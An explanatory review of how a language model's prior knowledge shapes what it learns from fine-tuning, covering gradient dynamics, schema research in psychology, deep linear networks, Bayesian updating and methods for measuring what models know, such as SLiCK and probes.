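# How prior knowledge shapes what language models learn and generalise from text

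## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually in stages. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then often train it again on new material, such as recent news or medical documents. By the second stage, the model already encodes a great deal about language and the world. Researchers want to know how that earlier knowledge affects what the model learns from the new text.

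Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on documents that treat a chosen false claim as true. One claim was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies, in January 2025. This reads like ordinary diplomatic news, and nothing in the model's earlier training data contradicted it because those data ended before that date. Another claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the pull between them to an eighth, rather than the actual quarter. Nearly every physics text in the earlier training data contradicts this. The same training procedure applies to both claims, so knowing the procedure is not enough to tell whether the model will learn them in the same way.

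### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities by doing arithmetic on the input and a very large set of stored numbers called parameters, most of which are called weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Everything a model retains from training is stored in these numbers, so there is no separate list of facts for a researcher to look up.

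Training sets the weights by guess and correction. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and a quantity called the loss measures how bad the prediction was:

loss = −log p(correct next token)

If the text does continue with "all", the loss in the example is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms. Had the model given "all" a probability of one in a thousand, the loss would have been about 6.9. An algorithm then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up or down a little. These slopes together form the gradient, and a gradient update moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

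new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate sets the size of the step. One update usually changes little, and training consists of a great many.

Prior knowledge affects the loss on a new sentence, because the loss depends on the probabilities the model assigned to the sentence's tokens before training on it. A sentence that the model could nearly have completed produces a small loss, and a sentence about inverse cube gravity probably produces a larger one, at least at the word "cube". The loss measures only how well the model predicted these tokens in this order, so a larger loss doesn't show that the model learns more physics from the sentence, or that the change in its weights will carry over to other questions about gravity.

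Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as an input passes through its layers. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. Some researchers look for a model's knowledge in its activations, for example by checking whether the activations at the word "Paris" indicate which continent the city is in.

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin describe the simplest kind, continued pretraining, in which training continues as if the new texts followed the old ones. Other kinds count only some tokens towards the loss. When developers train a model to follow instructions,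 for example, they count only the response tokens.

Prior knowledge means whatever a model's weights encode before the training under study begins. In a fine-tuning experiment, that is everything the model retains from pretraining and any training since. In a study of pretraining itself, it is whatever the model has learned by the point in question. "Knowledge" is a loose word here. It includes errors as well as truths, and using it does not imply that a model understands or believes anything as a person would.

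Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Many experiments use a cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It holds each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. Where a layer of the network used to compute W₀x from its input x, it now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

B and A are thin, so they hold far fewer numbers than W₀. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas B and A together hold about 131,000 if their narrow side, the rank, is 16. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, one can add BA to W₀ to get a model of the original size.

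Until that final addition, LoRA leaves the old weights unchanged, and training on the new text only learns a correction to them. That correction may still override the old answer, so LoRA does not guarantee that old knowledge survives. But it restricts what training can change, so a result obtained with LoRA may not hold for full fine-tuning.

A model can also use a new fact without any training, if the fact stands in the prompt, the text that a user supplies. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning and point out that it changes only the context and the activations, so that whatever the model learned has vanished when the conversation ends. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, set the two routes side by side. In simplified notation, with f for a fact, x for a question about it, θ₀ for the original weights and θ₁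 for the weights after training on f, the comparison is between

P(answer | f, x; θ₀) and P(answer | x; θ₁)

When the fact is in the prompt, the model can read it and its weights stay the same. When the model has instead been trained on the fact, it sees only the question, so any use it makes of the fact must come from the changed weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built their experiments on the same comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Success in one case is weak evidence about the other. A model might reason correctly from an inverse cube law in its prompt while its weights still favour the inverse square.

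### A strong claim and a weak one

The idea that prior knowledge governs new learning has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, models learn only what fits patterns they already have and retain nothing usable from the rest. The weak version is that how well material fits those patterns affects how a model learns it, such as how much training the model needs or how widely it applies what it learns. Psychologists have long discussed a human counterpart, in which people fit new information into schemas, which are organised bodies of existing knowledge.

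The strong claim would be refuted by one clear case of a model that learned and could use a fact that fitted nothing it already knew. But the fit has to be measured before training. Otherwise a defender of the claim could say that any fact a model learned must have fitted somehow, which would make the claim true by definition. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) provides one such measure, which is the probability the model gives to a text's key word, in its context, before it trains on the text. A low probability means that the text is surprising.

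Even with such a measure, a sentence that fits none of a model's existing patterns is hard to construct. Lampinen and colleagues trained models on sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". No model has prior knowledge of femps, but the sentence uses English grammar and makes an ordinary kind of comparison. If grammar counts as an existing pattern, nearly every sentence fits and the strong claim rules out almost nothing, so anyone defending the claim has to say which patterns matter.

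The weak claim is not very interesting on its own, because it would be surprising if fit made no difference. What matters is which effects fit has, how large they are and in which direction they run. Poor fit could slow a model's learning on one measure and produce a bigger change on another. Sun and colleagues tested one specific version of the claim, that the probability of a text's key word before training predicts how much learning the text disturbs unrelated answers.

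### Five outcomes that "absorbing" can mean

Slocum and colleagues also used the false claim that cakes are typically baked at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on texts that assert the higher temperature.

*Learning speed* is how much training the model needs before it can state the fact. The researcher might count how many updates it takes, or how many times the text has to appear, before the model continues "The usual oven temperature for a cake is" with 450.

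*Usable generalisation* is correct use of the fact in questions or tasks that were not in the training text. A use is correct if it agrees with what the text taught, even if the text was false. Slocum and colleagues, who call this generality, asked for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen, or a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget is a rather distant consequence of the fact, since it depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

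*Spill-over* occurs when a model uses a newly learned word or fact where it does not belong. For example, a model that has just learned a baking temperature of 450 °F might also give it for meringues or candle wax. Sun and colleagues call this priming, after a term from psychology. In one of their examples, they train a model on a text in which vermilion is the colour of joy, then test whether it also describes sand or polluted water as vermilion. The boundary between spill-over and usable generalisation is partly a matter of judgement. A model that gives 450 °F for cupcakes has arguably generalised well, and one that gives it for everything has not, but muffins could be counted either way.

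*Robustness* is whether the model maintains the claim when it is challenged, scrutinised or shown contrary evidence. A researcher can test this by telling the model that its recent training contained something false and asking it to answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the 450 °F figure over several turns.

*Retention* is whether the model can still use the fact after later training. O'Neill and colleagues, for instance, train a model on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then test it on the earlier ones. Retention is easy to confuse with robustness because both concern how durable a fact is. A robustness test applies pressure through the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, while a retention test checks the fact after further training has changed them.

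A text can score high on some of these measures and low on others. A model trained on a hundred copies of the sentence "Cakes bake at 450 °F" might complete that sentence perfectly after a handful of updates but still write 350 °F in the next recipe. It would have learned quickly without generalising usefully. A varied set of cookbooks and bakery manuals might take longer to have an effect but then change the recipes and oven code the model writes, yet the model might abandon the new temperature as soon as a user objects. In another case, the model might learn quickly but answer 450 °F to every question about an oven, and a researcher who asked only about cakes would miss the error. A model may also pass all these tests on the day of training and lose the fact after the next round of fine-tuning.

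So there are up to five answers to whether a model absorbed a text. A study that measures only recall of the trained sentence can refute an extreme reading of the strong claim, that text that doesn't fit the model's prior knowledge leaves no trace. It cannot show that the model can use what it recalls.

### Three meanings of "fits prior knowledge"

"Fit" is as ambiguous as "absorb". In the simplest sense, a new text fits when it states a fact that the model already partly encodes. A model asked for the year of some minor treaty may usually give the wrong year, but give the right one in two answers out of ten. The fact is then latent, meaning that it is in the weights in some form but is not the model's top answer. Training on a text that states the right year would strengthen something already present, which may not count as new knowledge.

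A fact can also be wholly new and still rest on familiar structure. To produce such facts, Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took a relation that models know, from places to continents, and gave each continent an arbitrary animal, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on sentences set in an imaginary novel, which say, for example, that the emblem of Italy shows the crab, and asked about places they had left out, such as Munich. No model could already have known, even partly, that Munich's emblem in this novel is a crab, but a model that sorts places by continent could work it out from the other examples without ever seeing the rule. Mehri and Schütze separate *active* facts, which support this kind of learning, from *inert* ones, which a model can recall but cannot build on in the given task. Familiar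 structure in their sense therefore requires more than the ability to name a place's continent.

Lampinen and colleagues made a similar separation by taking a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replacing its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". This removes the known content but keeps the real-world arrangement of categories and properties.

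In the remaining sense, a fact fits if it is new but plausible. Slocum and colleagues sorted their false claims into four grades, roughly by plausibility. The mildest grade covers events after the end of the training data, such as the Indonesian withdrawal. The second covers conceivable but false events from before that date, such as a golfer turning down a rival tour in 2022. The third covers technical falsehoods that sound right until one looks into them, such as Roman concrete that repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most extreme grade includes the inverse cube law. Key-word probability is a related but different measure, because a text can be surprising without contradicting anything. Hardly any text says what colour joy is, so "vermilion" is surprising in that sentence but contradicts no established fact.

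A claim can fit prior knowledge in one of these senses but not in another. The inverse cube law has a familiar structure, since it is a textbook formula with one exponent changed, but it is extremely implausible as physics. The Indonesian claim is plausible, but a model whose training data end before January 2025 cannot half know it. The claim about Munich's crab uses a known relation, but the choice of animal is arbitrary. Different experiments in this field vary different kinds of fit, often without varying the others, so a finding about one kind does not automatically apply to the rest. For example, if models learned half-known treaty dates quickly, that would not show how they handle a new law of gravity.

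## Why existing knowledge should affect new learning: the theory

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued for the idea of schemas in *Remembering* (1932). He had English readers study "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and write it out from memory at longer and longer intervals. Their versions grew shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and events that made little sense to an English reader tended to drop out. Bartlett thought the readers were rebuilding the tale from their schemas, so that their prior knowledge produced errors as well as memories.

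Bransford and Johnson (1972) showed that prior knowledge can help people understand and remember a text. They wrote a vague passage about washing clothes that never mentions clothes. Its opening, which Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* reprints for students, calls the procedure "actually quite simple" and tells the listener to arrange things into groups. According to InThinking, a publisher of teaching notes, 17 people heard the passage with no topic, 17 learned the topic after hearing it, and 18 learned it beforehand. All of them then rated their understanding and wrote down what they could recall. The people who knew the topic beforehand remembered substantially more than the others. Presumably everyone already knew how to do laundry, so the difference in recall depended on whether they could use that knowledge while they listened.

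Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, tested the idea in rats, using an arena 1.6 metres square with six wells of sand. On each trial a rat tasted a flavoured pellet in a start box, and more food of that flavour lay in the well assigned to it. The rats needed about a month to learn all six flavour-well pairs. The experimenters then replaced two of the pairs with new flavours in new wells nearby, and gave each rat one trial with each new pair. A day later the rats dug at the correct new well more than at any other.

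Rats need a brain structure called the hippocampus to learn such pairs. Two days after that single session, the experimenters destroyed most of it in ten of the rats. These rats still remembered the new pairs, so the memories must already have been stored elsewhere, probably in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Many researchers had thought this transfer took weeks. When other rats had the operation only three hours after learning, they performed at chance.

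To check whether the rats had simply become used to the task, Tse and colleagues trained nine rats in two rooms. In one room each flavour kept its place, while in the other the pairings changed every two sessions. The rats could therefore get to know the second room, its flavours and its wells, but could not learn a stable map of which flavour went with which well. They learned new pairs from one trial in the first room but not in the second, so familiarity with the room, flavours and wells was not enough without a stable arrangement.

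The advantage is less consistent in people. Van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues (2013) note in *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations* that people often remember material better when it agrees with a schema, but that the effect varies with the type of memory, the cue and possibly the delay before the test. In *Schematic memories develop quickly, but are not expressed unless necessary*, participants learned where images belonged on a screen. As time passed, the general pattern of locations had more influence on their recall of individual images, even though their knowledge of the pattern was fading.

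### A small network that already knows about fish

The rats' quick learning was hard to reconcile with complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) had proposed. On this theory, the hippocampus stores individual experiences fast, while the neocortex learns slowly and interleaves new items with old ones. The neocortex has to learn slowly because a neural network that learns something new quickly can lose much of what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic interference. *EPS mid-career prize*, a review of research on word learning, gives the example of a network trained to recognise spoken words. Training it on one new word alone then overwrites other words that rely on the same weights.

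McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, reused the network from the 1995 paper. The network had already learned about two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Given "robin" and "can", for example, it activated the outputs "grow", "move" and "fly". McClelland then trained it on one new creature at a time, without repeating any of the old material. Each creature came with two facts, what it is and what it can do. The trout was a fish that swims and the cardinal was a bird that flies, but the penguin was a bird that swims.

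The network learned the trout and the cardinal quickly and with little damage to its other knowledge. It learned the penguin more slowly, and its answers about the known birds and fish got worse. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) point out in *Integration of new information in memory* that the network could afterwards also supply fish-like properties of the trout that it had never seen stated, by generalising from what it knew about fish.

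McClelland traced the difference in speed to the error signals. Both facts about the trout move its connections towards the pattern the network already uses for fish, so the changes add up. One fact about the penguin moves its connections towards the pattern for birds and the other towards the pattern for fish, so the changes partly cancel. In a second simulation, he measured this by dividing the net change in the relevant weights by the sum of the separate changes. The ratio was 0.93 when the new creature was a trout or a cardinal, but only 0.27 for nonsense creatures that mixed incompatible properties, such as a plant that was also a fish. After five rounds of training, the average error on the relevant outputs fell from 0.81 to 0.47 for the trout and cardinal, but only from about 0.86 to 0.83 for the nonsense creatures. McClelland concluded that it is misleading to call such learning fast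 or slow, because its speed depends on prior knowledge.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The trout had no property that set it apart from the known fish, and the rats' new wells were next to old ones. McClelland remarks that both cases may be among the easiest kinds of learning, in which a new label attaches to an existing place. The network also had a separate input unit for the trout, so changing that unit's connections could not disturb what it knew about salmon. A language model has no separate unit for each new fact, and a sentence about trout is processed by the same weights as other text. The result about speed may therefore carry over better than the result about interference.

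### What one training step does

The loss from the previous section allows a more exact treatment. Before a language model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. A function known as softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

If the correct token is y, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The slope of the second term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ. The first term adds −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others, so

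∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i is the correct token, and pᵢ otherwise.

The gradient for each token is its predicted probability minus the target. If a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and "all" turns out to be correct, the gradient is −0.56 for "all" and +0.33 for "the". Training therefore raises the score of "all" and lowers that of "the". If the model had given the correct token a probability of only 0.001, that token's gradient would be −0.999.

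It may seem to follow that models learn surprising text faster. A toy case shows why they don't. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a single adjustable number, the log-odds z = log(p/(1 − p)) of the correct one. If training proceeds in very small steps, then

dz/dt = η(1 − p)

where η is the learning rate. Since 1 − p equals 1/(1 + e^z), one can integrate this to get

z + e^z = ηt + constant

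Starting from p = 0.001, where z is about −6.9, the model takes about 7.9/η to reach p = 0.5, where z is 0. Starting from p = 0.4, where z is about −0.41, it takes about 0.74/η. For the surprising answer, z rises faster as long as that answer is the less probable of the two, but it starts so much lower that reaching 0 takes more than ten times as long. The surprising answer's probability hardly changes at first, because the rate of change of p is ηp(1 − p)², which is 144 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.4.

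Learning time rises only slowly, however, as the answer's starting probability falls. An answer that starts at one in a million takes about 14.8/η, not quite twice as long as one that starts at one in a thousand. The effect of prior knowledge also depends on what counts as learned. In this toy model, the effect is large if a fact counts as learned once it becomes the top answer, but almost disappears if the model must be nearly certain. Reaching p = 0.99 takes about 110/η from 0.001 and 103/η from 0.4, a difference of only 7 per cent, because nearly all the time is spent on the last part of the rise.

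### Why training on one text changes other answers

In the toy case nothing else could change. A real model uses the same weights for every input, so a step that improves its answer to one question usually alters its answers to others. Let x be the training text and x′ some other question, and keep to two possible answers. Training on x changes the weights by η(1 − p(x)) times ∇z(x), where ∇z(x) lists how much each weight influences the log-odds at x. The log-odds at x′ then change by approximately

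Δz(x′) ≈ η · (1 − p(x)) · [∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)]

The term in square brackets measures how similarly the two inputs depend on the weights. It is large and positive if they depend on the same weights in the same way, near zero if they depend on different weights, and negative if a weight change that improves the output for one input worsens it for the other. The side effect of a training step is therefore an error multiplied by this similarity.

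Ren and Sutherland (2024) worked this out for language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives their formula for a full vocabulary:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the error from the previous derivation, predicted probabilities minus target. K is the similarity, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The formula holds for small steps and a single output token. The calculation is more complicated for whole answers, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it only to the first token of a response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, extends the same framework from ordinary fine-tuning to methods that train models on preferences or rewards.

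Prior knowledge determines both the error and the similarity in this formula. The error depends on what the model predicted, and the similarity depends on the model's weights, because the influence of each weight depends on the values of all the others, which come from pretraining. In Mehri and Schütze's imaginary novel, a sentence about Italy's crab can affect the answer about Munich if earlier training has led the model to treat European places alike. A network with random weights would have no basis for connecting the two.

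Similarity in this sense need not match similarity of meaning. A model may answer two closely related physics questions with largely separate weights, so what it learns about one fails to generalise to the other. Two unrelated sentences may also share a phrase that links them in the model, so learning a new fact from one changes what the model predicts for the other.

We can use the toy numbers to estimate how surprise should affect spill-over. Suppose the similarities stay fixed during training, and that another question is half as similar to the training text as the text is to itself. Raising the trained answer from p = 0.4 to p = 0.5 shifts its log-odds by 0.41 and those of the other question by 0.2. Raising it from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5 shifts its log-odds by 6.9 and those of the other question by nearly 3.5, or 17 times as much. On this account, a surprising fact takes longer to learn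 and changes other answers more in the process. Similarities change over long training, so the factor of 17 is only an illustration, but experiments on priming can check the direction of the effect.

### Known directions and new ones

The toy case had one adjustable number, and a network with several layers behaves differently. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for the simplest kind, a deep linear network, in which every layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. Even in this network, they found long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. They also found that learning was faster when the weights started from a form of pretraining than when they started out random.

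The explanation uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of data into independent patterns, or dimensions. In a table of living things and their properties, one dimension might capture what all animals have in common and another what separates birds from fish. Each has a strength s, which is larger the more of the data it accounts for. As *Neural networks* (2023), a survey of the field, explains, a deep linear network learns these dimensions one after another. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen give the formula for how much of a dimension the network has acquired by time t:

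a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) + s/a(0) − 1)

Here a(0) is the amount it had at the start and τ sets the time scale. The formula is the solution of a simpler equation:

da/dt = (2/τ) · a · (s − a)

The factor s − a is the remaining error and plays the same role as 1 − p in the toy case. The other factor, a, is how much the network already knows. It appears because a signal passes through two layers of weights, and each layer changes in proportion to the strength of the other. If both are close to zero, neither can change much, so the network learns an unfamiliar dimension very slowly at first, even though the error is largest then.

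The network takes (τ/2s) · ln(s/a(0) − 1) to learn half of a dimension. For a dimension of strength s = 4, that is about 1.04τ if it starts from a(0) = 0.001 and 0.14τ if it starts from a(0) = 1. A weaker dimension of strength 1 takes 3.45τ from 0.001. Learning is therefore faster when the network has a head start or the pattern is prominent in the data. Only a dimension that starts at exactly zero would never be learned, and random starting weights make an exact zero very unlikely. This theory therefore doesn't support the strong version of the claim about prior knowledge, because poor fit only slows learning.

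McClelland and colleagues then added an invented "sparrowhawk" to a network that knew eight living things. It was small like the network's sparrow and fierce like its hawk, and it had one feature of its own. The squared error on the new bird fell from 9 to about 2.5 after a few presentations, because the network could treat it as an average bird. To remove the remaining error, the network had to learn a new dimension that distinguished the sparrowhawk from the other two birds. With all nine items in the training mix, this took as long as it would have taken in a network that learned everything from scratch.

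Most real facts probably combine familiar and unpredictable parts. A report about a new medicine describes familiar types of drug, trial and side effect, but it also contains a name and some figures that the model could not predict. The model could therefore seem to learn the same text quickly when tested on the type of drug and slowly when tested on the exact dose.

Training the network on the sparrowhawk alone also damaged its old knowledge, severely for the two known birds, less for the fish and not at all for the plants. Mixing in all the old items prevented most of this damage. Showing each known bird once per round, each fish in one round out of five and no plants gave practically the same results per round, with an average of 3.4 presentations instead of nine. On this account, retention depends mainly on rehearsing old items that resemble the new material.

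These networks are tiny and lack the nonlinear steps that give language models much of their power. McClelland and colleagues argue that the main patterns also appear in the nonlinear networks they had used before. But nobody can yet list the dimensions of a large language model, so it is hard to predict which part of a new fact will be new to the model.

### The Bayesian account

One can also start from what a rational reader ought to conclude from a text, and leave the weights aside. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) names Bayesian models as an alternative to neural ones and credits them with being easier to understand. They rest on Bayes' rule:

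odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | claim true) / P(text | claim false)

The last fraction measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose a reader gives one claim a probability of 0.4 and another 0.001. To reach even odds, the reader needs evidence with a ratio of 1.5 for the first claim and 999 for the second. If each independent text is three times as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it is false, one text is enough for the first claim and the second needs seven. On this view, the same rule applies to plausible and implausible claims, and they differ only in how much evidence they need.

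Evidence adds up when expressed in logarithms, so this account resembles the toy calculation. In both, the implausible claim starts at log-odds of −6.9, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the starting odds. But Bayesian updating differs from training. If someone would have written the text whether or not the claim was true, as with fiction or propaganda, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the reader's belief should hardly change. A reader might also respond to a startling claim by trusting the source less. Training a model to predict the text raises the probability of its words in either case, and the model might achieve this by learning that texts of this kind make such claims.

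### Where the predictions differ

The table applies each account to the five outcomes. McClelland, Saxe and their colleagues wrote about small networks, and Bayes' rule describes ideal reasoning, so several entries are extrapolations to language models.

| Outcome | Error and similarity | Schema and deep linear networks | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Surprising tokens get a harder push but take longer | Fast along known dimensions, as slow as from scratch along new ones | Implausible claims need more independent evidence |
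| Usable generalisation | Reaches questions that depend on the same weights | A new item takes on the properties of its category | Reaches everything the claim makes more likely |
| Spill-over | Grows with surprise and similarity | Worst among close relatives of a poorly fitting item | None, apart from conclusions the evidence supports |
| Robustness | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | Given equal evidence, implausible claims give way sooner |
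| Retention | Later training on similar inputs can overwrite the fact | The same, unless training rehearses similar items | Complete, since unrelated evidence changes nothing |

All the accounts predict that poor fit with existing knowledge slows learning, so an experiment that finds this does little to decide between them. Testing the effect of repetition would distinguish them better. A rational reader who sees the same sentence a hundred times has hardly more evidence than after the first, whereas gradient training keeps changing the weights with every copy as long as some error remains. If varied documents from apparently independent sources worked no better than copies, that would count against the Bayesian account. If they worked better, the result would be harder to interpret, because training on varied wording is also more likely to change weights the model uses to answer other questions.

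In gradient training, the order of the texts also matters. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order, provided the reader takes every text into account. But gradient training favours the most recent text, so a model that sees a claim and then its denial may learn something different from one that sees the denial first.

A rational reader who came to accept an inverse cube law of gravity would also have to accept its consequences, and so revise their beliefs about the planets' orbits. On the similarity account, the model revises its answers about orbits only if they depend on the weights that the new texts changed, so it could state the new law and still describe orbits that follow the inverse square law.

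The accounts based on weights are weakest on robustness because they describe only how training moves an answer. Their equations don't describe how far an objection in the prompt shifts the odds, so they don't predict whether an answer pushed just past even odds is easier to overturn than one pushed to a probability of 0.99. The Bayesian account predicts that an implausible claim's low prior will still count against it when new objections arrive. Slocum and colleagues' four grades of plausibility offer one way to test that.

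## How researchers test what a model knew and what it has learned

To test any of these predictions, researchers have to measure what the model knew before training and what it can do afterwards. Both measurements are indirect, because researchers have to infer knowledge from the model's answers, its probabilities or its activations, and these can give conflicting evidence about the same fact.

### Four measures of prior knowledge

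The simplest test is to ask the model a question, take the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding) and mark the answer right or wrong. This takes little compute, but the result can depend on incidental features of the prompt. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-M for the capital of Toledo District, with different worked examples before the question. The model gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, with some examples and Belmopan with others, so a test using only one prompt could have shown either that it knew the fact or that it didn't.

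Repeated sampling draws many answers at random according to the model's probabilities, so it also finds facts that the model produces only occasionally. But it can miss very improbable answers, and it counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

A researcher can also compute the probability of the correct answer directly, even if the model would never produce it. For a question q and an answer a made up of n tokens,

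P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

This probability is hard to interpret on its own. The model may split it between "NYC" and "New York City", and a long answer scores low because its probability is the product of more fractions. The correct answer may also have a low probability and still be more likely than any wrong answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge as correct ranking. They collected right and wrong answers to a question, scored each one and computed

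K = pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The score can come from any source. The researchers tried P(a | q), a version adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels a proposed answer as true. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations for a question and answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. They trained it on about 2,000 questions and tested it on about 1,700 others, so the probe could not have learned the tested facts itself. Most of the training questions were ones the model answered correctly, each paired with a wrong answer the model had also produced.

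One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. P(a | q) ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight.

Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best other score's, though only 14 per cent higher for Llama. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to these candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9 per cent of all questions. Judged by sampling alone, the model would have appeared not to know these answers at all.

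The probe classifies an answer that someone has supplied, which is closer to recognition than to recall. A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes. A failed probe is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, because a different classifier or layer might have revealed it.

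Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies often don't give. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models using only their answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original article up to the point where the fact appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the missing name or date, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the article, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because encoding requires success on only one of two tasks, while knowing requires success on all four questions. But the definitions don't explain why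 the gap was wider for facts from little-read articles. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of these, against 99.5 per cent for popular articles, but it recalled only 63.3 per cent of those it had encoded, against 84.6 per cent for popular articles.

### SLiCK: sorting facts by repeated sampling

Before a fine-tuning experiment begins, each fact needs a label for how well the model already knows it. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) devised SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to assign these labels. It combines greedy decoding, written as T = 0, with sampling at a temperature T above 0. Sampling divides the logits by T before applying softmax, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. At T = 0.5, odds of 10 to 1 between two tokens become 100 to 1.

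For each question q with correct answer a, the researchers prepare ten prompts. Each begins with four worked examples of the same kind of question, such as four other people and their occupations. From each prompt, the model M produces one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at T = 0.5, which makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers in all. The measure is the share that match the correct answer exactly:

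P_Correct(q, a; M, T = 0) = correct greedy answers / 10

P_Correct(q, a; M, T > 0) = correct sampled answers / 160

The two shares determine the class.

| Class | Greedy share | Sampled share | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 1 | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Between 0 and 1 | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
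| WeaklyKnown | 0 | Above 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

In an invented example, suppose we ask a model for the year of a minor treaty, and none of its 10 greedy answers is right but 12 of its 160 sampled answers are. The shares of correct answers are 0 and 0.075, so the fact is WeaklyKnown. With one correct greedy answer it would be MaybeKnown, and with no correct answers of either kind it would be Unknown.

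The boundary between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is the least reliable, because one correct answer in 160 is enough to move a question out of Unknown. A model that guesses blindly and is right one time in fifty has a 96 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 160 independent samples. This matters for questions with few plausible answers, such as which country a place is in. But a model that gives the right answer on average once in 200 samples would miss it in all 160 about 45 per cent of the time.

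Gekhman and colleagues sorted EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from the database Wikidata, by how well PaLM 2-M knew the answers. They labelled 24 per cent of the questions Highly Known, 23 per cent Maybe Known, 17 per cent Weakly Known and 36 per cent Unknown. To check the Unknown label, they fine-tuned models on other questions and then tested them on the Unknown ones. Accuracy never exceeded 3.2 per cent, so a better prompt would have drawn out few of these answers. When they used P(True) to label a similar share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model answered many more of them correctly. Labels based on fewer than ten prompts were also less reliable.

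P(True) did better in *Inside-Out*, where it beat the other scores based on the model's output probabilities. But *Inside-Out* compares several answers to one question, while a cut-off for unknown facts compares answers to different questions. A model that tends to assign a high P(True) to every answer could do well at the first task and badly at the second.

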